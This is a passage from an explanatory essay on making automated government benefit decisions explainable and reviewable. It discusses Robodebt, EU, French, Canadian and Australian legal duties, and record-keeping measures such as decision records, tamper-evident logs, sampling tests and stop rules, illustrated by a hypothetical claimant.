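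$$150 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 5{,}400$$

weeks waiting. If the office launches at once and the software wrongly refuses 20 people a week, 160 people lose their payments before the log is ready. Should each need 38 weeks to win at a tribunal, they would go without for 6,080 weeks between them, so the early launch does slightly more harm. But if the office could put half of them right within four weeks, the total would fall to 3,360 and the early launch would be better. The comparison leaves out the officials' own mistakes, which favour the software, and the people who never appeal, who count against it.

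A state rarely has to choose outright between deciding quickly and being able to explain its decisions first. Saving the inputs and the version of the rules behind each decision takes far less work than making every decision intelligible, so an office in a hurry could save these records from launch and work out the explanations later. It could also pay applicants provisionally and check their eligibility afterwards, though it might then have to recover money from people who had already spent it.

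Not every automated system gets money to people who are waiting for it. Smith mentions a British tool for detecting sham marriages that considerably cut staff numbers and initial processing times. The savings went to the government. Delaying Robodebt would have cost the treasury money but spared everyone who received an unlawful demand.

### Whether approvals need records

If waiting harms people who would have been paid, an agency could let software approve claims from the first day but not refuse any until the records are ready. People whose claims are approved have no obvious use for an explanation. For higher-impact systems, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making similarly requires an explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service.

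Daly considers this a flaw, because bias can affect approvals as well. His example is Canada's system for temporary residence visas, in which software approves the eligibility of simple applications and sends complex ones to officers. Over time, the officers may learn to recognise a complex file and examine it more closely than they used to. The software's approvals would then have made refusal more likely for other applicants, but a court reviewing a refusal would probably see no evidence of this, and the people the software approved have no reason to sue.

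Approvals can also turn into burdens. If the office decides in two years that it overpaid Joan and demands the money back, she will need the record of the original approval. A single decision can also benefit and burden the same person. Margaret's level 3 gave her home care but denied her the larger budget of level 4.

It seems best to separate the duty to keep records from the duty to explain. An agency should keep records of every decision, since it can't compare refusals with approvals unless it has both, but it need only send explanations to people who lost something or who ask. The exception for approvals would then save staff from writing letters, which is most of the work, without losing records an investigator might want.

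### Rules that people can game

Agencies often say that publishing their rules would help people cheat. *Accountability in AI decision-making* (Jones, 2024) describes a British model that flags likely fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The public doesn't know what triggers a flag. If the Department for Work and Pensions revealed, for example, that the model flagged bank accounts opened in the past 30 days, a fraudster would wait until day 31 to apply.

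This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about signs of fraud and a poor one for secrecy about entitlement. A claimant who learns the income limit may lie about her income, but an honest one can learn whether to apply. Australia's Freedom of Information Act protects people who would have adapted lawfully. As OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* explains, an agency may not let an unpublished rule disadvantage somebody who could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about it. (OAIC is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government documents.)

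The risk that people will game the system is a reason to withhold an explanation from some people, but it doesn't excuse an agency from being able to produce one. If a fraud team doesn't know why its model flagged a claim, it can't tell whether fraudsters have learned to evade the model.

### Explaining to an auditor instead

An agency with good reason to keep something secret could explain it in confidence to auditors acting on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp call this indirect accountability, as opposed to direct accountability to the public, and compare it with the audits of company accounts that the law requires.

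Loi and Spielkamp argue that accountability requires more than letting an inspector see confidential documents. The auditor must have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and somebody, perhaps a court, must be able to punish an agency that refuses or lies. The auditor must also be accountable to the public, or responsibility is just spread across one more party. In the 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government that they examined, Loi and Spielkamp found little awareness that direct and indirect accountability rest on different rights. They also admit that financial auditing, their model, often fails, "sometimes spectacularly".

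Robodebt shows the risk of relying on a right to truthful answers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cleared the scheme in 2017 after a senior official had misled the Ombudsman's office. An auditor who could rerun cases from stored records would have depended less on what officials said. Being able to reconstruct decisions is therefore more important when accountability is indirect.

If the state owes reasons to the public in general, a trustworthy auditor may be able to receive them on the public's behalf, and an agency could lawfully run a system whose full workings stay secret. But the state owes Joan reasons because the burden fell on her. An auditor could report that the office's software is sound, and she still wouldn't know that the software had used the wrong income. The office should therefore give her the facts and the rule that decided her case, but it may show only the auditor the details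 that would help someone cheat.

*The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) suggests adding algorithmic audits to the duty of candour, which already requires public bodies to be open with the court about a decision under judicial review. Judges would then learn how a system works and what data it uses. British government bodies have used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood.

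### When existing law imposes the duty

Legislators and courts have attached duties to explain to different moments, and some of these duties have not started yet.

| Moment | Source | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Control the algorithm well enough to explain its decisions | In force for fully automated decisions |
| Before use | Canada's directive | Assess the system's likely impact | In force as government policy |
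| During use | EU AI Act, logging | Automatically log events in high-risk systems | Deferred to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| On request | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision | Depends on the high-risk rules |
| On request | EU Court of Justice, C-203/22 | Explain how an automated decision used personal data | In force |
| By general notice | Australia's Privacy Act | Describe the kinds of automated decision in a privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

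On 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws against the constitution, accepted a bill that let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so because of the bill's safeguards. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not fully automate the decision. The agency must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to her, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. The Council concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

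The French duty, now in Article 47 of the data protection act, comes closer than any of the other laws here to the argument for explaining first, and it resembles the stricter rule. An agency that obeys it has a lag of zero. A model that engineers retrain every quarter with officials' approval could pass the test about self-revision, but a score that nobody can explain would still be a problem. The duty doesn't cover systems that only advise an official. It also doesn't require an agency to prove before launch that it can explain its decisions, so an agency that wrongly believes it can may not find out until somebody complains.

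The Canadian directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system. When Daly wrote in 2023, the assessment had 48 questions about risk and 33 about measures to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high and irreversible impact. The level determines the requirements for peer review, human involvement and explanation. At the lowest levels, a general page of frequently asked questions can serve as the explanation.

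Much therefore depends on the score, and Daly suspects that a scheme like Robodebt might have escaped the high-impact category because its consequences were reversible. The directive also didn't apply to systems that were already running, and it provides no sanctions for departments that ignore it. The government has since amended it, but it is still a policy, not a statute. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want Britain to make impact assessments compulsory, either during the design of a system for government use or before a public body buys it.

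Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits count as high-risk. The logs are meant for spotting risks and monitoring the system, so they may not contain everything needed to reconstruct a decision about one person.

Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. That is short compared with the Australian tribunal's average wait of 38 weeks, and an office that kept its logs for only 26 weeks could have deleted them before the ruling. A careful office would preserve the log as soon as somebody appealed, but the log might already be gone if the person first complained in month seven.

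These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once they apply, the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Joan's original system would fall outside it, as would systems like Robodebt, which did the most damage.

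Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people who consider that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article therefore applies only to adverse decisions, but the affected person judges what is adverse. Because it sits outside the chapter on high-risk systems, lawyers could disagree about whether the Omnibus defers it. In practice, it is hard to see how anyone could use it before the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply.

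The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right they can use now. In 2023 Daly reported that the regulation contained no free-standing right to an explanation, only a right to high-level information about the system. The EU Court of Justice read it more generously on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, automatically judged the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be.

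The phrase "actually applied" excludes a description of how the system normally works. The Court also ruled that a company wanting to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. In that situation, France forbids full automation if an agency can't describe how its algorithm works. The EU ruling is more favorable to suppliers, but it leaves the person dependent on an official to review information she can't see.

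Although the case concerned a private company, the regulation also binds public bodies, which normally have a month to answer a request. The right covers decisions that software makes alone. To use it, people must know enough to ask.

Elsewhere, a person may have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Daly describes a Canadian case, *Barre*, in which the government took away two women's refugee status after comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected facial recognition software, which is known to be unreliable for women of colour. The judge set the decision aside, mostly because the decision-maker had given poor reasons for refusing to look into the software, but the women still did not know whether anyone had used it.

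From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of information used, the kinds of decision the program makes alone, and the kinds it helps with. Organisations that don't comply can face civil penalties.

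Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) notes that the duty applies to federal agencies and covers rule-based software as well as AI. Even a spreadsheet with formulas may count, according to Legal 500. Gilbert + Tobin's *automated decision making transparency under the privacy act* points out that old systems are not exempt, because the duty covers every decision made after the start date.

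Preparation time was short. The OAIC was still seeking views on the guidance in May through its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), and it announced its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) on 30 September, ten weeks before the start. The larger limitation is that a privacy policy describes kinds of decision rather than individual cases. Joan could read in one that software helps decide who keeps a housing supplement, but an agency could truthfully write that without being able to reconstruct a single case.

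### What agencies have disclosed so far

There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it concerns whether agencies disclose that they use software, which is much easier than explaining what the software did. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out through simple searches that an agency was using automation. The report was published in January 2026.

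| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it used automated decision-making | 4 |
| A reference to it, without confirming use | 9 |
| Nothing about it | 10 |

None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions, and none of the four was clear about how it used them.

The evidence doesn't show that 19 agencies were hiding something. Authority to automate isn't proof of use, and OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they used automation. It counts two further agencies that outside sources suggested were using it, though its detailed results appear to mark three. On that evidence, four of six or seven known users disclosed their use. OAIC acknowledged that its own guidelines had never told agencies to include automation in the operational information they must publish.

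One regulator had published a statement that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, yet software was calculating fees in its online portal. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator needn't be AI, but it would have misled readers.

The four agencies that did disclose included Services Australia, whose officers' entries triggered the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, and the health department that runs the aged-care tool. An agency can evidently disclose its software and still account badly for the results.

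OAIC promised to add automated decision-making to its guidelines, and reissued the relevant part, *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme* (2026), in July. In comments on a draft, the Department of Education supported transparency but wanted any extra administrative burden to be "appropriate and well-targeted".

Britain has had similar trouble with voluntary publication. The previous government promised records of the automated tools used by its 16 biggest departments, but the deadline of 31 July 2024 passed without an update, according to Jones. More records have appeared since. Jones proposed putting the reporting standard into law.

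Australia may change its rules on automated government decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally prevent software from exercising discretion.

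The government's bill on disability support would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said on LinkedIn that the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, but would instead make automated decisions harder to review.

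## Design measures that shorten the lag

An agency can improve its records without waiting for a new law. Joan's office spent its 60 weeks noticing the problem, working out what the system had been doing, and changing it. Different measures shorten different parts of that delay, and the table lists them roughly in the order an agency would use them.

| Measure | What it helps with | Main cost | Use by real agencies |
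|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-to-law map | Working out what the software does | Lawyers' and programmers' time | DEWR is mapping its system, eight years after launch |
| Contract terms | Getting records from a supplier | A higher price | Proposed, with no published results |
| Trial running | Noticing faults early | Double work and a later launch | Australian aged care, on earlier versions |
| Decision record | Reconstructing a case | Design work and privacy risks | US disability claims, in part |
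| Tamper-evident log | Showing whether anyone changed a record | Extra software and an outside witness | Estonian state registries |
| Automatic check of letters | Noticing invalid reasons | Translating the law into logic | None, but researchers tested it on past cases |
| Sampling test | Noticing missing records | 59 reconstructions | None known |
| Staged expansion | Keeping exposure low | Running two systems at once | DEWR is restarting its powers one at a time |
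| Replay after changes | Noticing new faults | Maintaining a set of test cases | Normal practice, which DEWR sometimes skipped |
| Rehearsed appeals | Noticing unusable records | Staff time | None known |
| Stop rule | Acting quickly | Interrupted decisions | Agencies have paused systems, often late |

No agency appears to have published a trial that tested how much any of these measures shortened its lag. An agency's use of a measure shows only that it can be put into practice.

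### Linking each rule to the law

A rule-to-law map has a row for each rule in the software. One row for Joan's office might read: "Rule 14: count all pay received in the calendar month. Authority: housing act, section 9(2). Approved by J. Marsh, legal team, 3 February." If Parliament amends section 9, staff can search the map for every rule that depends on it. When a claimant asks what the software did, staff can trace the rule to the section behind it. A rule with no entry under "Authority" is a problem unless it is a technical rule.

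If a lawyer and a programmer each spent two hours on every rule, the 370 rules in DEWR's documents would take 1,480 hours, less than one person's working year. The work would actually take longer because rules interact, but mapping a system after launch takes longer still. Deloitte's review ran from December 2024 to June 2025, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). It mainly established that the links were missing, and DEWR then had to start supplying them.

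Each row of the map depends on someone's interpretation of the act, which could be wrong. A lawyer who hasn't seen the code should therefore write some test cases directly from the act, because tests based on the coded rule will repeat any mistakes in it. For a learned model, which has no written rules, the office can still record the legal authority for using each input and for acting on the score.

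### What to put in the contract

Joan's office lost its old rule versions because its supplier had no duty to keep them. Before signing, the office could have required the supplier to:

- keep every version in a form that still runs
- give the office the logs in a readable format, including after the contract ends
- give notice of every change and wait for approval
- answer a tribunal's questions within a fixed number of days
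- deposit the code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier closes or refuses to cooperate.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest three ways to write such demands into a purchase. A buyer can make a feature mandatory, award points for it when comparing bids, or test it before accepting the system. Their example of a mandatory clause requires that an official be able to override every AI recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. An acceptance test seems especially useful here. The office could withhold the last payment until the supplier has reconstructed ten cases the office picked.

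Cobbe and colleagues likewise want buyers to be able to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. Neither paper reports what happened when an agency used such terms. Without them, the school district in the Houston teachers' case had no way to check the scores it was using to dismiss people. Suppliers will probably charge more for these terms, and some may not bid, but a buyer has far more bargaining power before it signs than after a claimant has appealed.

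### Running without effect on anyone

In a trial run, the software processes real cases while officials still decide them. Nobody's payment depends on the software, so exposure stays at zero. At 400 cases a week, Joan's office would have 3,200 pairs of results after eight weeks. If officials and the software disagreed in 5% of them, staff would have 160 cases to investigate and would soon discover that the income figures were missing. Staff should also examine some of the cases where the two agreed, since both can be wrong.

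A trial run might well have exposed the errors in Arkansas. Nurses were already setting home-care hours there, so comparing their figures with the algorithm's would have revealed large cuts like Tammy Dobbs's before anyone lost care.

A trial provides information only about the version tested. The trials of Australia's aged-care tool, for example, involved earlier versions and earlier legislation. A trial also can't show how officials will behave once they rely on the output. It saves no labour while it lasts, so people waiting for a faster service wait longer. An office can shorten the trial by running the software on past cases, if it still has the data as they stood when officials decided those cases.

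### One cancellation, field by field

Suppose Joan's office had kept a decision record when it stopped her supplement. Under the published formula, a monthly income of 1,700 should give her 250.

| Field | Entry | What a tribunal can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and time | HS-4417, 2 April, 02:14. Record created at 02:14 | Which decision this is, and whether the office wrote the record later |
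| Trigger | Monthly payroll file from her employer | Why the office looked at her case |
| Result | Supplement of 250 a month stopped from April | What she lost, and from when |
| Inputs | 1,700 paid on 2 March for February. 1,700 paid on 31 March for March | Whether the facts were right |
| Rule | Rule 14, version 3: count all pay received in the calendar month | Which rule the software applied that day |
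| Legal authority | Housing act, section 9(2): income "earned in the month" | Whether the rule matches the law |
| Calculation | 600 − 0.5 × (3,400 − 1,000) = −600, so the supplement is 0 | Whether the software followed the rule |
| Software | Build 3.2.1, with the location of the archived copy | Whether an expert can replay the case |
| Human steps | A clerk released 212 letters at 09:05 and opened none of the files | Whether anybody considered her case |
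| Options | Section 9(5) allows payment to continue in hardship. The clerk's screen had no button for this | Whether anybody could have used the discretion |
| Letter | Copy of the letter, which gives an income of 3,400 as the reason | Whether the office told her the ground it acted on |
| Limits | No finding that Joan misreported her income | What other officials may conclude from the decision |
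| Challenge | Review by the appeals team, within 28 days | How and when she could object |

A tribunal could find the error in a few minutes. Joan's employer paid her February wages late, so two months' pay arrived in March. The software correctly applied rule 14, but the act counts income when people earn it, not when they receive it. Her March income was 1,700, and the office owes her 250.

The record also shows a fault that Joan might never have raised. The act lets the office keep paying someone in hardship, but the clerk had no way to do so. Without the "options" field, a tribunal could have assumed that the clerk had considered hardship and rejected it.

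Most of these entries cost almost nothing to store. At five kilobytes each, a year's 20,800 records would take up about 100 megabytes. Deciding on the fields, connecting them to the software and keeping old versions costs more. Records for a language model need more fields, including the prompt, the retrieved documents and any draft that an official edited.

Software can fill in nearly all of this, but a person has to supply the reasons for a judgement. Australian government guidance called *Accountability* tells agencies to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning when a decision requires discretion, but leaves the choice to them.

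### How *Record Sufficiency* compares

Brandes proposed a general standard for such records in *Record Sufficiency*, published in November 2026. A record is sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the result, see its limits, work it out again, and challenge it. If nobody can work the result out again, the record must give the reason.

He derives ten questions from these uses. Who claimed what? Why was the matter not already settled? What material did the decider use? Who decided? Which rule applied, and how? What resulted, where, and for how long? What does the result *not* establish? What must stay true for it to hold? Can someone derive it again? How can someone challenge it? He justifies each question by imagining a record with answers to only the other nine and identifying a use that would fail without the missing answer.

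Joan's record covers most of his questions, and its "limits" field follows his proposal, though it would need another entry saying that the result depends on the payroll file being correct. Her record also lists the options on the clerk's screen, which his questions don't cover.

The question about why the matter was unsettled fits Joan's case badly. Brandes thinks an ordinary event log is enough when mechanically applying an agreed rule settles a matter, and Joan's office would have said that rule 14 settled hers. The office was wrong, and it couldn't have known in advance which cases would be disputed. A benefits office should therefore keep the full record for every decision.

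Brandes also wrote four automatic checks, which test whether a record has the right structure, contains the fields its subject requires, leaves no answer empty, and contains no contradictions. He tested them on 164 copies of three invented records, each copy containing one defect. The structure check caught all 51 copies with a deleted section and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. Together, the four checks caught every defect, but Brandes acknowledges that he designed both the checks and the defects.

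His most useful results show what the checks can't catch. He changed one record so that a split vote among reviewers appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed all four. An accurate record of a decision that misapplied its own rule also passed, but a reader could find the mistake by following the rule, as a tribunal could with Joan's record.

Brandes then looked at 25 real statements of reasons, each from a different online platform. EU law requires platforms to give such a statement when they restrict somebody's content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a compulsory field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and he checked the grades, so the counts are approximate. The paper includes no test of whether readers can use a sufficient record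 better than an ordinary one.

Agencies should rely as little as possible on compulsory text boxes, because hurried clerks will paste in a stock phrase. Software can copy the actual income figure every time.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

Since a false record can pass every check, a tribunal may want to know whether anybody altered it. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file produces a different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same one is practically impossible. The log links each record $r_i$ to everything before it:

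$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data together. If someone changes Joan's April record in June, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the office should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the national audit office, every evening. The outsider learns nothing about Joan, but can later prove that the log has changed.

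Estonia has used hash-linked records to protect state registries for more than a decade, so the technique can work in government. It protects only what staff log, so it can't stop them from logging a false statement or leaving a decision out.

A related technique deals with secret rules. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed that agencies use cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before launch, an office publishes

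$$c = H(x \,\|\, k),$$

where $x$ is its set of rules and $k$ is a long random number. The public can't read the rules from $c$, and $k$ stops anyone from testing guesses. If a judge later asks for the rules, the office hands over $x$ and $k$, and the judge's expert checks that they produce the published $c$. The office can't substitute better rules after the event.

The judge still needs to know that the software used those rules on Joan. Kroll and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The office could prove that the committed rules, applied to Joan's committed data, gave the result in her letter, without disclosing which signs of fraud it looks for. The proof would not establish that her data were correct or that the rules were lawful. For a benefits office with open rules, an archived copy and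 a nightly fingerprint would provide most of the same assurance more cheaply.

A shared standard could spare each agency from designing its own log. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing one for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Until there is a final version that suits its system, an agency has to specify the log's fields itself in the contract.

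### Checking a letter against the law

An office could also test each explanation before posting it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks explanations for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The system is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a language model with formal logic.

A language model translates the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a citation to its source, and translates the agency's explanation in the same way. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compares the explanation with the rules. If they conflict, the solver lists the regulations involved. A conflict means the stated reason doesn't support the decision, though the decision could still be right.

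Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took 50 cases from California's public register of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They tested each case as it stood and again with the outcome reversed, so that, for example, an explanation about excessive income accompanied an approval. The solver gave the right answer in 97.7% of tests. It got every test right in four categories and 90% right on student status.

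It was less reliable at naming the regulation responsible. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken citations, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The weakness on income matters because income is probably the most common reason for a refusal like Joan's.

Reversing an outcome also creates an error that is much more obvious than most real ones. A realistic test would include letters that cite an expired limit or leave out an exemption. The tests don't show that the system can find these subtler errors, and no agency has used the system.

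In one of the 50 cases, the solver accepted a reason that omitted the figures needed to check it. San Diego County stopped a man's food benefits in 2020, and the notice's one-sentence reason was that his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The missing figures are in the hearing record, which shows that he earned US$728.11 a month from working 14 hours a week at US$12 an hour and received another US$1,950.30 in unemployment benefit.

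The choice of limit also matters. The county's calculation used the ordinary limit of US$1,354, while the paper's logical version used US$2,082, a higher limit for certain households. This man's total of US$2,678.41 exceeded both, but for somebody earning US$1,700, the result could depend on which limit the programmer had encoded.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that the method suits fixed thresholds better than discretion. It might flag Joan's letter if the logical rules correctly distinguished earned pay from received pay, but it could not be used to decide whether her hardship justified an exception.

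### A test with 59 decisions

An office can find out whether its records work by trying to use them. Suppose an outsider picks 59 decisions at random and the office reconstructs every one within ten working days. If it could really reconstruct only 95% of its decisions, the chance of 59 successes would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

If an office can reconstruct every decision in a random sample of 59, there is 95% confidence that it can reconstruct at least 95% of all its decisions. An office that could reconstruct exactly 95% would have a 0.048 chance of passing this test, and one with worse records would have a smaller chance. With 58 cases the chance would be 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit.

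An office with one failure in 59 cases hasn't passed. An office whose true success rate is exactly 95% would have at most one failure about 20% of the time, so 58 successes give only 80% confidence. To allow for one failure, the office would have to plan for 93 cases from the start. It can't add 34 cases after seeing the failure, because with that second chance an office at exactly 95% would pass about 7.5% of the time.

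The office should first find out why the case failed. A clerk may have lost one file, or the software may omit the income of everyone with two employers. After fixing the cause, the office can draw a new sample of 59 decisions, and it should publish both attempts.

The test is so demanding that an office that can reconstruct 99% of its decisions will still fail it 45% of the time. Much smaller samples can expose very poor records. Joan's office lacked usable records for 30% of its decisions, so a sample of ten would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of those decisions.

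Serious problems can remain after a pass. At 400 decisions a week, a 5% failure rate means that 20 people a week can never get an explanation. Many of them may belong to one group, such as people whose employers send paper payslips. If that group makes up 3% of cases, a sample of 59 has a one in six chance of missing it, so the office should also sample small groups separately.

The outsider should draw the sample from the list of payments and letters, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any decision that was never logged. Some of the decisions should be old enough for the data and software to have changed since. A recent decision may be possible to reconstruct only because the next monthly update hasn't yet replaced the income figure it used. Even perfect reconstructions of all 59 decisions wouldn't show that any of them was right.

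*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a much broader audit, with 56 criteria covering a system's data, model, code and wider setting. The criteria come from published work and a group of experts. Such an audit could find faults that the sampling test misses, including discrimination. But an auditor who confirms that a log exists still needs to test it on some cases.

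### Expanding in stages

An office can run the sampling test on its trial decisions and repeat it each time it expands the trial. Suppose it starts by automating 40 decisions a week and leaves the other 360 to officials. If a fault appears after four weeks, it could have affected up to 160 decisions instead of 1,600. The office should choose the 40 at random, because a system that starts with easy cases will pass easily and won't be tested on hard ones until it is running at full volume.

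Staging means paying for two systems at once, and similar people may get different treatment for a while. DEWR is taking a similar approach by restarting its paused powers one at a time, each after its own checks. It resumed the first cancellations only in late October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Replaying old cases after every change

Every update can introduce a fault, so the office should keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun them before each release. Someone has to explain every result that changes. One test case in which staff removed a demerit would probably have revealed the fault that DEWR's 2023 repairs introduced.

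Unchanged results in a replay can also indicate a problem. After Parliament changed "must" to "may" in April 2022, a rerun of old cancellations would have given the same results as before, which should have worried anyone who knew the law had changed. After an amendment, a lawyer needs to work out which results should differ before the programmers run the test.

When South Africa's grant agency rechecked its refusals in June 2020, it showed that a mass rerun can achieve a great deal. But the agency did this after complaints, not as a condition of launching the system.

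### Rehearsing an appeal

An office can rerun an automated decision and get the same result without being able to explain it to the claimant. To test whether it can explain its decisions, a colleague from another team could pick a real one each month and ask, as the claimant would, why it was made. The office would then have to answer from its records within a tribunal's deadline, and someone who doesn't know the case would judge whether the answer makes sense.

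If Joan's office had rehearsed one appeal in week 2, the clerk would have found only a status code and a date, and the office would have learned of the problem then instead of in week 30. Rehearsals should include the cases of people who are unlikely to appeal, such as those who lost £20 a month, because real appeals rarely bring these cases to anyone's attention. Rehearsals would take a few staff days a month, though staff might prepare too well if they knew which case was coming.

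### Deciding in advance when to stop

After lawyers first warned that its cancellations might be unlawful, DEWR took almost ten months to stop them. A stop rule sets in advance what evidence is enough to halt decisions, who gives the order, and what happens to claimants in the meantime. Joan's office might suspend all new refusals when a lawyer advises in writing that a rule is probably unlawful, when a replay produces different results that nobody can explain, or when three of the 59 cases in a monthly sample fail.

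The threshold of three balances the risk of stopping an office unnecessarily against the risk of missing poor records. An office that can reconstruct 99% of its decisions would stop unnecessarily in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If its records worsened and it could reconstruct only 90%, the rule would have about a 94% chance of stopping it in the first month.

The office can stop refusals and keep paying existing claimants while officials review the doubtful cases, though it may overpay some people. It also has to test the switch that stops the refusals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman records that DEWR paused cancellations under section 42AM on 24 September 2024, but according to Deloitte, the software still cancelled 45 people's payments between October and December.

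### How staff respond to record-keeping

Record-keeping can make people more careful. Of the 100 practitioners surveyed for *Accountability Capture*, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people changing records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing them back after the audit. The respondents worked in many sectors, mostly outside government, and their accounts are self-reported, so the figures can't show how often officials falsify records. Still, if a benefits office punishes clerks for slow cases, they may well adjust the times.

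A tamper-evident log would expose a bulk change to records it had already sealed, but not an entry that was false when it was made. To catch a false entry, an auditor needs a second source that the clerk doesn't control, such as the employer's payroll or the tax authority's copy. It also helps if managers don't use the same records to rank their staff.

### Privacy and unread records

Joan's record contains her wages, her employer and perhaps evidence of hardship. Thousands of such records would interest thieves. Cobbe and colleagues warn that police and people running surveillance programmes may want them too, and recommend strict access controls and a log of everyone who opens the data. Only 18% of surveyed practitioners said possible reuse of the data was a concern for their organisation's record-keeping.

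The office therefore needs to set a deletion date for each record that leaves Joan time to appeal. It might keep the full record until the time for appeals and debt recovery has passed, then delete the personal details. If the log links fingerprints of the records instead of the records themselves, the chain will remain intact after the deletion. But the office will no longer be able to reconstruct the decision about Joan, so protecting her privacy means losing some accountability. Brandes's proposal does not cover retention or access control.

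Accurate records are useful only if someone reads them. Reading all 400 of the week's records at ten minutes each would take 67 hours, or nearly two full-time employees, while reading 59 would take about ten hours. A one-page summary at the front of each record, with the full log behind it, would also let Joan find the two payslips without searching through 4,000 pages.
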